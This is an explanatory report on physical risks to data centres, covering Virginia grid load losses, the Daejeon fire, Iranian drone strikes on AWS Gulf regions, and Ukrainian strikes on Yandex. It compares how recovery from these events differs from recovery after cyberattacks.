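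This was a sensible precaution for each data centre, but together the data centres created a problem for grid operators. Power stations were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using, which raised the grid's frequency, and the voltage rose because the lines were carrying less power. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024, though operators had to bring the voltage down. NERC warned that a sudden return of demand could also cause problems.

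A similar loss followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a line failure in Northern Virginia led to a loss of about 3,800 MW, the largest recorded by PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, which disturbed the voltage so much that others, drawing 1,099 MW, disconnected too. These two figures add up to slightly more than the overall drop. The loss equalled about a third of Virginia's operating data-centre capacity, which Song and colleagues put at 11,300 MW.

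PJM's operators cut generation and restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30-minute limit, and the grid suffered no significant harm. The event is still worrying because it was two and a half times the size of the 2024 loss and again began with one ordinary fault. Larger swings could damage equipment or set off further failures. When many sites leave the grid at once, they also all rely on their batteries and generators at the same time, and a customer may have chosen some of those sites as backups for one another.

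PJM wants data centres to "ride through" brief voltage dips by staying connected until the voltage recovers. Song and colleagues found that grid operators in Texas, Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France already required this, while PJM and the operators in Great Britain and Tokyo did not. Cooper (2026) wrote in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to Texas's new standard were about to open in November 2026. Cooper argues that firm rules need not slow construction, but runs ON.energy, which has a commercial interest in such rules.

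Just before the July 2026 event, on 16 July, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposed rules passed NERC's final ballot in October and would cover sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM expected NERC's first set of standards to leave out the ride-through requirement, which would follow in 2027, three years after the first large loss in Virginia.

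### When the equipment is destroyed

AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic could recover within hours because their machines were intact. Engineers corrected a file, restarted software or moved work elsewhere. These outages show how a failure spreads, but they provide little evidence of how long recovery would take after the loss of a building.

On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon as workers were moving batteries away from the servers. The fire directly damaged 96 government systems, and staff shut down hundreds more to protect them after the cooling failed. Postal banking, digital identity cards and many online public services stopped, and restoring all the systems took months. Officials first put the number of stopped systems at 647, then raised it to 709 about two weeks later, after recovering the management system that held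 the full list.

The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of working files that civil servants kept on G-Drive, an online storage system. Most of the other systems had copies of their data elsewhere, but the government had considered G-Drive too large to copy to another site.

The Daejeon centre was not an AI data centre, and an AI developer would be better placed in one respect, because it could easily keep copies of its models in several places. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes. Training data and customers' files can be far larger, and a developer might be tempted to leave them in one place for the same reason the South Korean government did. Even with copies of everything, the developer would still have to replace any accelerators that burned.

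The damage in Daejeon was confined to one site, and the surrounding power lines and roads still worked, but a natural disaster can be worse. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped 2,660 American data centres against federal hazard scores and found that more of them were in high-risk areas for earthquakes, hurricanes and tornadoes than for other hazards. The zones of an AWS region are close enough together that one hurricane could flood data centres in several of them, bring down their power lines and block the roads used to deliver fuel to their generators.

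## What happened when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres?

On 1 and 2 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and a strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain. The Stack, a technology news site, said this was apparently the first military attack on a hyperscaler's data centres.

The United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran on 28 February and killed its leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American military bases (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). AWS had regions in two of those states, having opened one in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the UAE in 2022 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

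### The first two days

News reports disagree about how many sites Iran hit and when. The best source is the public status log that AWS (2026) updated during the disruption. AWS's Emirati region has three availability zones, mec1-az1, mec1-az2 and mec1-az3. At about 4:30 pm local time on Sunday 1 March, something struck a data centre in mec1-az2. AWS at first reported only a local power problem. Five hours after the strike, it added that "objects" had hit the building and started a fire.

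Firefighters shut off the building's power, including its backup generators, while they put out the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

That evening the other two zones mostly kept working. S3, the AWS service that stores customers' files, worked normally, and AWS reported that customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected. But so many customers were already moving into the remaining zones that some had to wait for a new server or accept a different type. Some requests to look up or change network settings also failed, even for customers trying to set up in a healthy zone.

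Shortly before 10 am on 2 March, AWS logged the first problems in Bahrain and, three minutes later, new faults in the UAE. It soon confirmed that a second UAE zone, mec1-az3, had lost power. These times show when AWS noticed the faults, which may have been some time after the strikes. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates both strikes in the UAE to early on 1 March, but AWS logged the second zone's power loss on the morning of 2 March.

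AWS did not mention drones until almost 36 hours after its first report. It then confirmed that they had "directly struck" two of its Emirati sites and that one had landed close enough to a third site, in Bahrain, to damage it. Some early coverage missed this distinction. For example, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles had struck all three.

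The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut power to the equipment inside. At some sites, water used to fight the fires did further damage. AWS had to repair the power and cooling systems, consult the local authorities and check that the buildings were safe for its staff. Its estimate of the recovery time grew from several hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months by 30 April.

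### Why the undamaged zone also suffered

No drone hit mec1-az1, and AWS expected servers already running there to continue. But many AWS services operate across the region and spread their data and software over all three zones. AWS built S3 to survive the complete loss of one zone, but when the second zone failed, a large share of attempts to save or retrieve files failed. DynamoDB, the database service at the centre of the October 2025 outage, also returned many errors. Other services that depend on these two then failed, including one that runs customers' programs and another that monitors their systems.

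After the second strike, customers in mec1-az1 could not start more machines because AWS could not launch new servers anywhere in the region. When launches resumed, AWS limited them. Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, would have had half the accelerators it needed and no way to add the rest locally. The AWS management console, which its engineers would have used to request more, was also partly out of order.

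AWS looked for repairs it could make in software while the buildings were still closed. It changed S3 to run on the remaining equipment, and by the afternoon of 3 March customers could store and retrieve new files. Many older files were still inaccessible, and AWS warned that full access to them depended on restoring the damaged sites. DynamoDB had barely improved by then, whereas in the October 2025 outage, when its machines were intact, it was working again after about three hours.

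On 3 March, at least 25 AWS services were disrupted and another 34 were working poorly, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). AWS eventually listed more than 130 affected services for the Emirati region alone. By mid-November only five of them had returned to normal, all global services, such as the console, that AWS also runs from elsewhere.

### Banks, payments and taxis

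The large banks Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank reported serious outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Christian reports that Careem, an app that millions of people in the UAE use to order taxis and food, stopped working.

The evidence linking each failure to AWS is uneven. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, for example, blamed a regional IT disruption when its app went down and did not name AWS, according to The Stack. An unnamed source told Reuters that the outage had affected financial institutions that rely on AWS. The timing makes the link very likely, but companies seldom describe their own failures in as much detail as AWS did.

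As soon as the second zone failed, AWS told customers in the UAE to move to another region, and later that day it recommended Europe. Bahrain was the closest alternative, but it had been having problems since that morning. A company that had chosen Bahrain as its backup for the UAE would have found both regions damaged within a day.

Some customers were not free to follow AWS's advice, because banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian says they had to choose between a long outage and breaking the law. Copying the data to another provider in the same country would satisfy the law, but the copy would be exposed to the same war. Christian thinks governments may eventually change these rules to allow backups abroad.

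### Bahrain goes offline

On 3 March AWS stopped posting public updates and began writing to affected customers directly. Its public log for the Gulf has no entries between then and 30 April, although AWS lost the rest of the Bahrain region during that period. The main sources for those weeks are news reports and claims by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

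| Date in 2026 | Reported event in Bahrain | What Amazon has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A drone strikes close to an AWS site | Physical damage and the loss of one zone |
| Late March | Drone activity disrupts the region again | The disruption, but not direct damage |
| About 1 April | Missiles hit a telecoms site that houses AWS equipment | No comment on the strike, but the loss of a second zone in April |
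| 21 July | The IRGC claims to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure with cruise missiles | Nothing about this strike |

*AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (Capacity, 2026) describes the late-March disruption in Bahrain, which AWS blamed on events outside its own systems. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that a strike about a week later damaged servers. The day before that strike, the IRGC had threatened American technology companies in the region, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). On 2 April the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain, probably referring to the same attack.

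AWS has never said which attack disabled the second zone. The strike at the start of April best fits the dates it has given. The region was unavailable by the end of that month, so the cruise missiles of July, if they hit anything, did not cause the outage. Any damage they did may still have mattered, because AWS was trying to recover customers' data at the time. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported Iran's claim of the July strike without independent verification. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on AWS's dashboard a day later.

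### The data that Amazon could not restore

On 15 September AWS published its findings on both regions. In the UAE, it could not restore access to resources and data "hosted exclusively in the mec1-az2 Availability Zone", the first zone hit. It was still trying to recover those in the other two zones, as well as the region's shared services. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything customers kept only in that region. The damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand.

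Both findings apply only to data stored "exclusively" in the affected location. A rented server's virtual disk, for example, exists in a single zone, so a customer with a disk in mec1-az2 and no copy elsewhere lost its contents permanently. A customer with a copy in S3, which spreads files over several zones, still had some chance of recovering it. In Bahrain, a copy in another zone did not help, and only customers with copies outside the region could recover their data.

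AWS reports that most customers in the UAE were able to restart in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Most customers in Bahrain left before the second zone failed. They had about a month to do so, because AWS began urging them on 2 March to copy their data elsewhere. Customers in mec1-az2 had no such warning, because the first strike cut them off.

AWS has not said publicly how many customers lost data, how much they lost, or exactly what destroyed it. Fire, water and later strikes are all possible causes, and the cause may differ between sites.

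AWS had been advising customers to move their data out of the region since the second day, but several reports in September presented this advice as new. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, for instance, reported that AWS "now had to tell customers" to move their data. The new information in September was that some of the data was gone. AWS promised an update on the UAE in the following months and on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for reopening either region.

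### Did Iran mean to hit Amazon?

Haranas reports that the IRGC claimed responsibility for the March strikes and gave Amazon's support for the American military as its reason. The pattern of damage is consistent with that claim, because drones hit sites in two separate Emirati zones within about 18 hours.

There is also some evidence against deliberate targeting. In Bahrain the drone missed, and it may have been meant for something else nearby. The IRGC described its April attack as its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" companies, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attack on Amazon a month earlier. The IRGC may have counted the March strikes as part of its campaign against American forces, or it may have claimed them only afterwards. The strikes in the Emirates were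 probably deliberate, but it is less certain that the near miss in Bahrain was.

There is little doubt that the attacks from April onward were deliberate, whatever the missiles hit. The IRGC presented the April attack as revenge for the killing of Iranians. Ynetnews' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that it had warned it would target American "intelligence companies" specialising in information technology if the killings continued. In July it gave another reason: American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction in south-western Iran.

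The IRGC had also published a list of about 18 companies it intended to attack. Particle.news' *Iran's Revolutionary Guard Claims Strike on Amazon Cloud Site in Bahrain* names nine of them: Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta, Boeing, Tesla, HP, Intel and IBM. Some of these build or run AI systems, but Boeing makes aircraft and Tesla is best known for cars. The list looks more like a selection of prominent American companies than a plan to stop AI services. Analysts who spoke to Kahn connected the March strikes with AI's growing strategic role in war, but the reasons the IRGC gave in the spring were military support, spying and revenge.

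### What the strikes did to AI services

The services disrupted in both regions included SageMaker and Bedrock, two AWS products for AI customers. Bedrock offers models from several developers. A Gulf company that used either product locally would have had to switch to another region or stop using it.

The best-documented losses were nevertheless in banking, payments and ride-hailing. AWS's public log does not show how many accelerators, if any, were in the damaged buildings. Any effect on the world's supply of AI computing was probably small, because the two regions are a small part of AWS's network and the largest AI campuses are in the United States. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic could also keep serving the Gulf from elsewhere.

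The effect on military AI is unknown. The American armed forces use AWS to run a version of Anthropic's Claude for unclassified work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected them. There is no public evidence that the strikes weakened American operations, if that was the IRGC's aim, and the military could have been running Claude in another region.

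Customers who left the Gulf also needed machines elsewhere. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that capacity for AI inference was already scarce. A bank's ordinary servers are fairly easy to replace in Europe, but a customer that needed several thousand accelerators at short notice might have had to wait.

### The bill, and the redesign of Stargate UAE

Amazon can afford the damage. AWS's revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending for the year. By the end of April, Amazon had suspended the relevant billing in both regions. Customers who lost data or spent weeks rebuilding their systems abroad may have suffered proportionally more.

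Insurance is a further cost for companies still planning to build in the Gulf. Commercial property policies usually exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate war cover, which insurers can reprice or withdraw when fighting starts. This cover is expensive for AI data centres because accelerators pack so much value into one building. On a $30 billion campus, each extra percentage point in the premium rate would cost the owner $300 million a year.

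*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) puts the price of the country's most ambitious AI project at $30bn. The project is called Stargate UAE, after OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. It was originally planned as a single campus of about ten square miles near Abu Dhabi, with a capacity of 5 gigawatts. Even after subtracting the power for cooling, this would be far more than Microsoft plans for its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin.

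Iran named the campus as a target. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was quietly revising the plan because of the war (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The UAE would replace the single campus with smaller sites in several places, with stronger buildings, and was also considering putting some data centres underground. The account rests on unnamed sources, so the details may change.

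OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the project's capacity, or about 1,000 MW, but had not signed a lease well over a year after the announcement in May 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware. The war may have made OpenAI hesitate, but it can't explain the whole delay, because most of that year had passed before the first strike.

### The threats of October and November

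In October Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, warned that Iran could attack again, striking data centres, AI facilities and cables across the region, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026). CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* reports that the threat covered American-owned sites and depended on fighting resuming. *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, also tied the threat to further American attacks and pointed to the billions of dollars invested in the region.

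The IRGC had explained its earlier strikes mainly as retaliation. The October warning was meant as a deterrent, and it named AI facilities. Data centres suit such a threat because they are expensive and belong to companies with influence in Washington. The damage in March also made the threat more believable than it would have been a year earlier.

At the end of November Iran went further and claimed that attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause an economic crisis worse than the Great Depression, Stephen N R reports in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*. The physical loss of Gulf data centres could hardly do that by itself, since even a campus as large as Amazon's in New Carlisle holds only a few per cent of the world's AI compute. A crisis on that scale would have to come mostly from frightened investors. But Iran can make building in the Gulf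 more expensive without launching another drone, as long as insurers, lenders and tenants believe that it might.

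## What happened when Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres?

In September 2026 Russia began attacking data centres in Ukraine, and in October Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centres belonging to Yandex, one of Russia's largest technology companies. Yandex runs a search engine, a taxi app, a payment service and a cloud business, and it trains its own AI models. The strikes shut two sites and disabled part of the third. All three supercomputers that Yandex uses for AI were at those sites.

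### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

Russia hit data centres in Kyiv on three consecutive days, from 23 to 25 September. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), the first strikes damaged data centres housing two internet providers' equipment, and about 100,000 households had trouble getting online. Damage to an exchange point, where providers pass traffic to one another, also interrupted service in two regions well outside the capital. The next night a strike destroyed a data centre housing machines of the web-hosting company MiroHost. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) counts at least six damaged Ukrainian data centres in all.

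One of the companies, Datagroup, had its data centre in a Kyiv office building and kept all its services running from backup sites. Another, Cosmonova, had to shut its data centre, which was in a different office building, and several television channels went off air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Cosmonova lost no customer data because it had copies elsewhere, but keeping the channels on air would also have required machines ready to use those copies.

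Russia's Defence Ministry justified the attacks by saying that the data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". InternetUA's *Цифровий детокс* (2026) reports that, after strikes on the data centres of two telecoms companies on 27 September, the ministry said they supplied the army with internet and mobile connections. The same day, the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!"

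Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads the Ukrainian parliament's subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military or government networks. A Ukrainian official would be unlikely to announce such damage, so his statement is weak evidence that there was none. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia's main aim was to hurt the economy. In its view, Russia chose a series of economic targets because its battlefield offensives had failed, starting with ports and railways and most recently data centres. The two explanations are compatible, because the same commercial network can carry soldiers' messages and shoppers' payments. But the joke about a detox suggests that the ministry welcomed the effect on civilians.

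The effect was limited because Ukraine has thousands of internet providers. Losing one data centre can cut off a provider's customers or part of a city, but providers and government advisers think Russia is unlikely to shut down the internet nationwide. Customers may still have to pay more as providers repair or replace their equipment. Ukrainian officials responded by moving equipment underground, putting data in the cloud and relocating some systems abroad, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026).

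### Three strikes in four days

Ukraine first hit Yandex on the night of 7 to 8 October, at a site in the Ryazan region. Eyewitness pictures appeared to show a fire at the machine-tool factory that houses the data centre. Britain had imposed sanctions on the factory in 2024 over its links with Russia's defence industry. Antoniuk wrote that day that it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the factory, the data centre or both. Two more Yandex sites were hit within three days, so it is hard to believe that the data centres were hit by accident. President Volodymyr Zelensky also told reporters "We always respond in kind", acknowledging that Ukraine was attacking data centres in retaliation.

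| Date in October 2026 | Region | Damage | Yandex's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ryazan | Fire, and the site shuts | Moves work to its other sites, but limits customers' ability to add machines |
| 9 | Kaluga | Part of the site stops working | Says it is very hard to give a date for restoring the equipment |
| 11 | Vladimir | The site shuts completely | Runs its cloud in emergency mode and tells customers to consider recovery plans outside it |

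The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 MW, roughly a ninth of the IT power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Part of the Kaluga site kept working, so Ukraine did not knock out all of that capacity. The lost computing was small compared with the largest American campuses but large for Yandex.

Yandex regularly held drills in which it shut one of its six data centres and moved the work to the others, according to a BBC report cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. After the first real strike, the company followed much the same procedure. It said the remaining sites were operating normally, though the monitoring group NetBlocks found connectivity on Yandex's network had fallen to around 70 per cent of its usual level.

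The same plan could not cope with three strikes. Suppose a company has six equal sites, each able to do 100 units of work, and keeps just enough capacity free to survive the loss of one. It can take on 500 units. If it loses one site, the other five can still do all the work. If it loses two, a fifth of the work stops, and if it loses three, two-fifths stops. Yandex's real shortfall is unknown, because its sites differ in size and it has not disclosed how much spare capacity it had. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group, took the switch to emergency mode as a sign that Yandex had none left.

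Meduza also argues that Yandex did not design its data centres with drone attacks in mind. It infers this partly from a change to the user agreement after the strikes, which excluded liability for drone and missile attacks. This is weak evidence, because companies often disclaim liability for risks they have planned for. The drills are stronger evidence. Planning for the loss of one site makes sense for fires and power failures, which rarely affect two distant sites in the same week, but an attacker can strike another site the next night.

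By 22 October, Ukraine had hit a data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one of the social network VKontakte, as well as Yandex, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The extent of the damage at the Sberbank and VKontakte sites is unclear. The trade publication ServerNews reported that Sberbank's systems were all working normally after the attack, in an earlier report linked from its article *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

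### What stopped when Yandex stopped

Many Russians use Yandex several times a day, often for unrelated things. After the strikes they had trouble reading email, opening stored files, calling taxis, ordering food and paying in shops. In some homes, Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, stopped working, as did the lamps and other devices people control through it.

The trouble with payments caused particular alarm. Some Yandex Pay users could not reach any of their money. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again. Anyone with no cash or other account would have nothing to spend until the service returned.

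Other companies' services failed because they ran on machines rented from Yandex Cloud. These companies included the supermarket chain Magnit, the fast-food chain Vkusno i Tochka, the property-listings site CIAN and several news sites. Users also reported problems with the services of St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and the Russian part of TikTok. Commercial courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings. There were also problems with services for continuous glucose monitoring, which people with diabetes use to track their blood sugar. Someone whose monitoring fails can usually test a drop of blood instead, but may miss a warning during the night.

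The disruption reached other countries because Yandex runs some of its foreign services from Russia. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food through its apps, and users in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems.

Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but it has not disclosed how many the strikes affected. Even that number would not show how many people had trouble, since one customer might be a fitness studio and another a supermarket chain. Some reports of failures are based on users' complaints rather than company statements.

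AI services also stopped, and the Associated Press reports lasting disruption to Alice and to AI chatbots. The effect on AI is therefore easier to see here than in the Gulf. Alice's users were affected because the strikes took machines needed for inference offline. Any damage to the supercomputers would mainly affect Yandex's future models.

Zelensky claimed that Ukraine benefited because fewer Russian bots meant less hatred and provocation on social media. Cybersecurity experts found that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 per cent of its usual level. But a bot is any program that visits websites automatically, including the harmless ones that search engines use to index pages. Yandex owns a large search engine, so some of the missing traffic may have come from its indexing bots.

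The attacks on Ukraine damaged at least twice as many data centres as the attacks on Yandex, yet they seem to have interrupted fewer kinds of service. One likely reason is that so many Russian businesses and households relied on the same company. The comparison is rough because the Ukrainian sites may have been much smaller, the damage varied from site to site, and Ukrainian companies had spent more than four years preparing for Russian attacks on power stations and other infrastructure.

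### Restoring the services

While the strikes were still going on, Yandex reached agreements with three competitors, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud, to help its customers move their data and services more quickly. This was unusual, because cloud companies normally try hard to keep their customers. However, customers who moved to another Russian provider were still exposed to the war. VK Cloud, for example, belongs to the same group as VKontakte, whose data centre Ukraine hit later in the month, although there is no public evidence that the strike affected VK Cloud's customers.

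Over the weekend of 10 and 11 October, Yandex changed its terms of service to treat attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons as force majeure, meaning events beyond a company's control that excuse it from its contractual duties. Customers may therefore find it harder to claim compensation. It is less clear how the clause applies to the first two strikes, which came before the change. Yandex did waive its charges for all cloud services until the end of the month, much as AWS had suspended billing in the Gulf.

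On 29 October, less than three weeks after the last strike, Yandex announced that it had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). A company can restore a service without repairing the building that used to run it. Most experts had predicted that repairs to the damaged sites would take months, if not years. Replacing the equipment will take about six months by the estimates that the newspaper Kommersant collected, which would mean until about April 2027.

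Much work remained after "key functions" were restored. The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that on 10 November engineers were still working to bring every service fully back. At the end of October, Yandex had withdrawn its revenue forecast for the year.

Yandex Disk, which stores people's photographs and documents, came back slowly. On 28 October users could reach about 96 per cent of the data, according to Infox.ru's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 96% данных на «Диске»* (2026). Some had all their files back, while others were still missing some. By 19 November the figure was 99.55 per cent, and Yandex said that a file that would not open was not necessarily lost, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). On 2 December the technical director of the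 division that runs Disk said that 99.9 per cent of files were available and that the service had lost no data (*Яндекс Диск сохранил все данные в результате сбоя*, Чикало, 2026). All these figures come from Yandex. If they are right, the great majority of users had their files back within two months, and the rest were still waiting in December.

### The data that Yandex lost

On 10 November Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of Yandex Cloud customers' data and could not restore the remaining 2.84 per cent. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the company's report for 2025. That is more than a hundred times what the South Korean government lost when its G-Drive burned, although losing old log files matters far less than losing the same volume of working documents.

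The loss of under 3 per cent was probably spread very unevenly among the 64,000 customers, though Yandex has not published the distribution. If every customer had lost the same share, most might have managed without it. At the other extreme, the same total could mean that about 1,800 customers of average size lost everything. The truth may be closer to the second case, because a customer who kept everything on a few machines in one building could lose it all in one fire.

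Yandex blamed the losses on critical damage to its equipment and on the affected customers having no backups on its platform. It said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, so those copies must have been somewhere the drones did not destroy. That was a better outcome than in Bahrain, where only copies outside the region helped.

The explanation puts much of the responsibility on customers, who did have the tools. But until the strikes they had to turn backups on themselves, and a small business might reasonably have assumed that a large cloud company was already keeping a second copy. Yandex now turns backups on by default when a customer creates a virtual server, which should protect people who never think about the setting. Customers with older servers may still need to turn backups on, since ServerNews describes the change as applying to new ones.

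Yandex is also spreading its cloud over more places in Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls the new availability zones secret because the company has not disclosed where they are. Secrecy may make the zones harder to attack, but it also makes them harder for customers to assess. If Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, rented machines in two of these zones, it could not check whether they were far apart or used different power supplies.

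Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister for digital development, said his ministry was discussing with the Defence Ministry how to protect Yandex's sites.

### Did the AI supercomputers survive?

Yandex's three supercomputers are called Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Chervonenkis is Russia's most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputer, and it ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were both at the Ryazan site, so the first strike stopped two of the three. Galushkin was at the Vladimir site, which Ukraine hit three days later.

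For more than two weeks, Yandex said nothing about the condition of its data centres. During that time, four computing specialists told the news site T-invariant they were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza republished the article as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). The specialists reasoned that smoke can spread much farther than flames, and that soot conducts electricity. Soot that settles between the fine metal tracks of a circuit board can cause short circuits that burn it out, and other products of combustion corrode the metal. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing damaged NVIDIA chips could take years.

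On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the statement. The machines were not yet running again, but the company intended to keep using them to train language models.

Neither account is easy to verify from outside. The specialists were right that smoke can ruin a server, but they could only infer how each fire spread and whether smoke reached these servers. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had every reason to reassure customers and investors that month, and it may have called machines "unharmed" when they needed cleaning or a few new parts.

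The supercomputers probably survived mostly intact. A company would gain little from transporting wrecked machines, or from promising a restart it knew was impossible. The best test will be whether they return to work and whether Yandex keeps releasing new models trained in Russia.

Even undamaged supercomputers cannot train models until they are in a building with enough power and cooling, and engineers must test thousands of connections after a move. By 26 October, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov had been out of action for 18 days. Yandex has not said whether the strikes interrupted a training run or whether it had a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere.

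Losing AI chips matters more in Russia than it would in the United States, because American export controls bar NVIDIA from selling its advanced AI chips to Russia. An American developer that lost a few thousand accelerators could eventually order more or rent some from a hyperscaler. Yandex could not quickly replace lost chips even if it had the money, which helps explain why moving the machines was worth the trouble.

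Some of the gloomiest forecasts predate Yandex's statement. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race". T-invariant warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan as early as November. Those judgements would be more convincing if the supercomputers had burned. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026), published two weeks after the statement, describes the strikes more cautiously, as a further difficulty for an industry already short of chips and electricity. If the chips survived, the delay to Yandex's training will more likely last months than years, provided that the new locations have enough power and Ukraine does not hit them too.

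## How does a physical attack differ from a cyberattack?

A physical attack damages buildings, equipment, power, cooling or cables by force, fire or sabotage, while a cyberattack harms a system through its software or network connections. Either can stop a data centre. A cyberattack can reach machines all over the world at once, but it usually leaves them in working order, so engineers can restore them within hours or weeks. A physical attack damages only the places it hits, but the owner may need months or years to replace what it destroys.

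The table shows the usual pattern, though almost every row has exceptions.

| | Physical attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| What it damages | Buildings, machines, power, cooling and cables, plus any data with no copy elsewhere | Software, data, accounts and settings, and occasionally machinery |
| Repair time | Hours for a cut cable, months or years for a destroyed building | Usually hours to weeks |
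| Does one repair protect other sites? | No | Yes, if they run the same software and install the correction |
| Reach of one attack | One site, plus the services that depend on it | Potentially every machine with the same weakness |
| What the attacker needs | A person on the spot, or a weapon with enough range | Skill or bought tools, and a way in |
| Identifying the attacker | Usually easy after a drone or missile strike, harder after sabotage | Often slow and uncertain |
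| Likely retaliation | Force, often against the same kind of target | Sanctions, prosecutions or more hacking |
| Usual aims | Disruption and destruction | Theft, spying, ransom and disruption |

### Repairing software and replacing equipment

Rebuilding a burnt data centre does not protect the others, but engineers can copy a software fix to any number of machines at almost no cost. After the October 2025 outage, for example, AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide, although it had failed in only one region.

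Recovery from a cyberattack can be slow because engineers have to find out what the intruder changed before they can trust the system again. Brian Higgins, a security expert and former police chief interviewed in Sheprak's *The Looming Threat Landscape for Data Centers*, warned that an intrusion may go unnoticed for months. By then the backups may contain the malicious code too. But a cyberattack leaves the building, the machines and the power supply in place.

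In an interview published in January 2026, Higgins estimated that physical repairs take "hours, days or even weeks". That is reasonable for a cut cable or a vandalised generator, but less than two months later, Iranian drones put most of an AWS region out of service for over eight months.

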